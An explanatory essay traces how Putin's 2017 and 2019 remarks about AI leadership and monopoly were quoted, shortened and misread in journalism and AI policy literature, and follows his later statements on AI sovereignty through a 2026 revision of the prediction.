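Deputy Prime Minister Maksim Akimov said that a federal AI project might cost around $1.3 billion over six years, if the government approved it. That is more than $200 million a year, compared with the $12.5 million that Bendett had estimated for Russia's annual domestic investment in 2018. The two figures don't measure the same thing, but the difference suggests that the government had become more serious about AI.

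The two statements are easy to confuse. Putin made the first to schoolchildren in 2017 and the second in 2019 at School 21, a training centre for programmers that the state had set up with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. English versions of both contain the words "rule the world", which came from headlines in 2017 but from a Russian state agency's translation of Putin's own words in 2019. The surest way to tell the statements apart is by the condition Putin gave, which was being the "leader" in 2017 and having a "monopoly" in 2019.

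Defense One immediately blurred the difference between Putin's 2017 remark and his later one. It reported that Putin had "reiterated his belief" that AI would give unprecedented power, "including military power", to any government with a big enough lead. But the sentence it then quoted is about "someone" having a monopoly, and does not mention a lead, governments or the military. "Reiterated" is partly fair, because Putin said in the original Russian that he had made the point before.

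### The 2017 line in policy writing

Writers on AI policy mostly kept quoting the 2017 version. Horowitz (2018) opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, with it and credited Putin with bringing AI from the laboratories and "the basement of the Pentagon to the forefront of international politics". That is a lot to attribute to one remark, because China had already announced in July 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

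Horowitz quoted the sentence about threats that are hard to predict but left out the ones that followed, about monopoly and sharing. He treated the remark as an example of a belief spreading among politicians and executives rather than as a boast, and most of his article is about whether that belief is true.

Horowitz's answer depends on what kind of technology AI is. He compared it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which are useful for almost everything, rather than to a particular weapon. If companies keep making the main advances and armies can adapt them, the technology should spread quickly, and whoever was first would not stay ahead for long. But if the important military uses turn out to need secret research, or computing power that only the richest can afford, being first would matter much more.

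He also argued that inventing a technology matters less than using it well. The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first imagined it as a base for battleships' spotter planes. The Japanese and American navies turned it into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. By that reasoning, the leader in AI could still lose to a country that had better ideas about how to use it.

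The RUSI Journal, which belongs to a British defence think tank, published *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?* in 2019. The title puts Russia where Putin had said "whoever", so a reader who sees only the title would think he had promised Russian rule. The article itself is sceptical. Its subtitle sets "Putin's Rhetoric Against Russia's Reality", and according to the summary, Russia's aspirations may not match its ability to develop AI.

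Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, written for a journal of the US National Defense University, also changed the subject of Putin's sentence. He wrote that Putin expected "the nation that rules in AI" to become ruler of the world, and gave this as an example of the ambitions of America's potential adversaries. He added that China's president, Xi Jinping, was "less outspoken" but had committed China to becoming the dominant AI power by 2030. The comparison wrongly makes Putin's remark look like a similar commitment.

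Davis also compared the remark to a line he attributed to the American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, "Whoever rules the waves rules the world". There is no sign that Putin was thinking of Mahan, but the parallel is a good one because it shows that someone can state a general rule and still want his own country to benefit from it. Mahan's rule applies to any country, and he also campaigned for a bigger American navy.

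Academic papers used the line in other ways. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on making advanced AI safe, presents it as typical "arms race" rhetoric but misquotes it as saying that the leader in AI will become "the leader in the world". *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Social, Economic and Ethical Consequences* (2021) cites it and China's 2030 target as proof that "the race is on". *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a paper on the European Union's AI law, uses the quote to introduce a section on the danger of an AI arms race and says it has "attracted constant publicity" since 2017.

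| Work | Who gains power | What they become | What the quotation is there to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | "Whoever becomes the leader" | "ruler of the world" | AI's arrival in international politics |
| *AGI Safety Literature Review* | "whoever becomes the leader" | "leader in the world" | Growing arms-race rhetoric |
| Davis | "the nation that rules in AI" | "ruler of the world" | The ambitions of US adversaries |
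| *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Social, Economic and Ethical Consequences* | "Whoever becomes the leader" | "ruler of the world" | That a race is under way |
| *Taxonomy to Regulation* | "the one who" becomes the leader | "ruler of the world" | The danger of an arms race |

None of the five includes the monopoly sentence or the sharing sentence with the quotation. Most of the September 2017 news reports about Putin alone included at least one of them, so the policy literature was less complete on this point than the journalism it drew on. The five reproduced the prediction itself more accurately, and only Davis changed who the leader was.

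### Is the quotation evidence of a race?

Putin told the pupils what leadership in AI would bring. His remark is evidence of what he thought was at stake, and so of a possible motive for racing, but it does not show that Russia or anyone else had started to race. China's 2030 target is better evidence of a race because it is a goal with a date.

Critics of arms-race language have mostly objected to it in general and said little about this quotation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* comes closest to discussing it. It cites work by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric of an AI race and contrasts that rhetoric with the cooperation that already existed between universities, companies and other organisations. On this view, talk of a race, including Putin's remark, can encourage one.

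*Taxonomy to Regulation* explains how that could happen even if, as many writers say, the competition is not really an arms race. States may be in a *security dilemma*, in which each one's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the others, who respond in kind. It then matters less whether Putin was predicting or boasting. If other governments believed that a rival was aiming to rule the world through AI, they would have reason to speed up, and quoting Putin without his objection to monopoly makes that belief more likely.

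Another criticism, made in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), is that officials and AI companies, especially in the United States and China, use the idea of a race to argue against regulation. Its examples include the American senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The paper's argument is about race rhetoric in general and doesn't rely on Putin's remark, but it suggests why the short version of the quotation is more useful for this purpose than the long one. The full passage, which includes the sentences about monopoly and sharing, could equally support a call for international cooperation.

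American politicians have since made similar remarks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else and will stay there. The first statement is as general as Putin's. The second is a boast about an existing lead, whereas Putin said "if we become leaders". The paper warns that racing could end with people losing control of AI altogether, in which case the ruler would not be a country.

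People who think the quotation does reveal an intention can reply that Russia acted on it. Putin demanded sovereignty in AI in the 2019 speech, and on 10 October that year he signed a decree approving a national strategy up to 2030. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The goals include "leading positions the world over" in AI. According to the strategy, Russia has considerable potential to become an international leader, mainly because of its strength in mathematics, physics and programming.

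That is a serious ambition, and it suggests that Putin was doing more than making conversation with schoolchildren, but it is far short of ruling the world. The strategy aims for Russia's "entry into the group of world leaders", which implies that there will be several leaders and that Russia was not yet one of them. It also objects that a few leading participants in the global market were trying to secure their dominance by putting up barriers to everyone else. This repeats the fear of monopoly from 2017, now from the point of view of a country that expects to be shut out. The strategy is good evidence that Russia wanted to compete, but it can't show that Putin was announcing a plan for dominance two years earlier.

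### From monopoly to dependence

In 2017 Putin objected to anyone monopolising AI anywhere, but in later speeches he narrowed the objection to Western dominance of AI in Russia. At an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023, he called the "monopolistic dominance" of foreign AI technology in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", the Associated Press reported.

His reasons had changed too, and he now complained that Western systems learned from Western data and could ignore Russian culture. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and he was presenting AI as part of a wider quarrel with the West over values.

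Putin returned to the subject in November 2025. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reported that he wanted a task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models (systems that produce content such as text and images) because such models could influence the views of entire nations. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy can power Russia’s AI, says Putin*, he said that Russia "cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems" and needed a complete range of its own generative AI. He called this a question of "state, technological, and, one could say, value sovereignty".

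In 2017 Putin cited nuclear technology as an example of something Russia shares with the world, whereas in 2025 he proposed small nuclear plants to power data centres that would keep Russian users' information inside Russia.

### Quote of the day, and second thoughts

The 2017 line was still circulating on its own in July 2026, when the technology site TechRadar made it a "quote of the day". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*, mentioned that Putin was speaking to students but placed his comments "in the context of national security" and left out what he said about monopoly and sharing. The headline called the remark "an outlook on geopolitical dominance", and the line beneath it said Putin had long seen AI as "the pathway to dominance".

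Putin did talk about sovereignty and future wars in the 2017 lesson, so describing the context as national security has some basis. But the event was a careers fair for teenagers, and the description fits the 2019 meeting much better. The word "pathway" also suggests that dominance was his goal. Meyer had corrected that impression within three days of the lesson, but a headline could still create it nine years later.

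On 26 November 2026, four months after the TechRadar item, Putin himself returned to the prediction at AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises in Moscow. According to Anadolu Agency's Turkish report *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, he recalled saying about ten years earlier that the country that took the lead in AI would rule the world. He said the situation had since changed radically and that having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority.

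The Russian business outlet RBC interpreted the speech the same way. Its article *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* ("Putin has revised his words about the 'lord of the world' in AI") adds that superiority now requires people and autonomous systems to work together. This view is convenient for the president of a country that does not make the leading models, but it is also close to what Horowitz argued in 2018 about invention and use.

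The rest of the speech was about dependence on foreign technology. Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) quotes Putin warning that someone abroad could press a button and make everything stop working, or secretly use the software for their own ends. He reminded the audience that foreign "partners" had left Russia and put the businesses that relied on them in a difficult position.

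Reports of Putin's revision disagree about what he was revising. Anadolu refers to a country that *leads*, which is closer to the 2017 remark, while RBC describes the earlier claim as one about a *monopoly*, which is the 2019 version. Both use "country", where the 2017 remark had "the one who" and the 2019 remark had "someone".

Infox.ru missed the revision and announced in its headline that the leading country in AI *will* become lord of the world, as if Putin were making the prediction again. It quotes him as saying that he had spoken of this ten years ago, but leaves out the change of mind that follows in Anadolu's account, so he appears to endorse the old prediction. Infox published the item at 18:43, while other outlets were still filing stories from the conference, and may have missed the revision in its haste.
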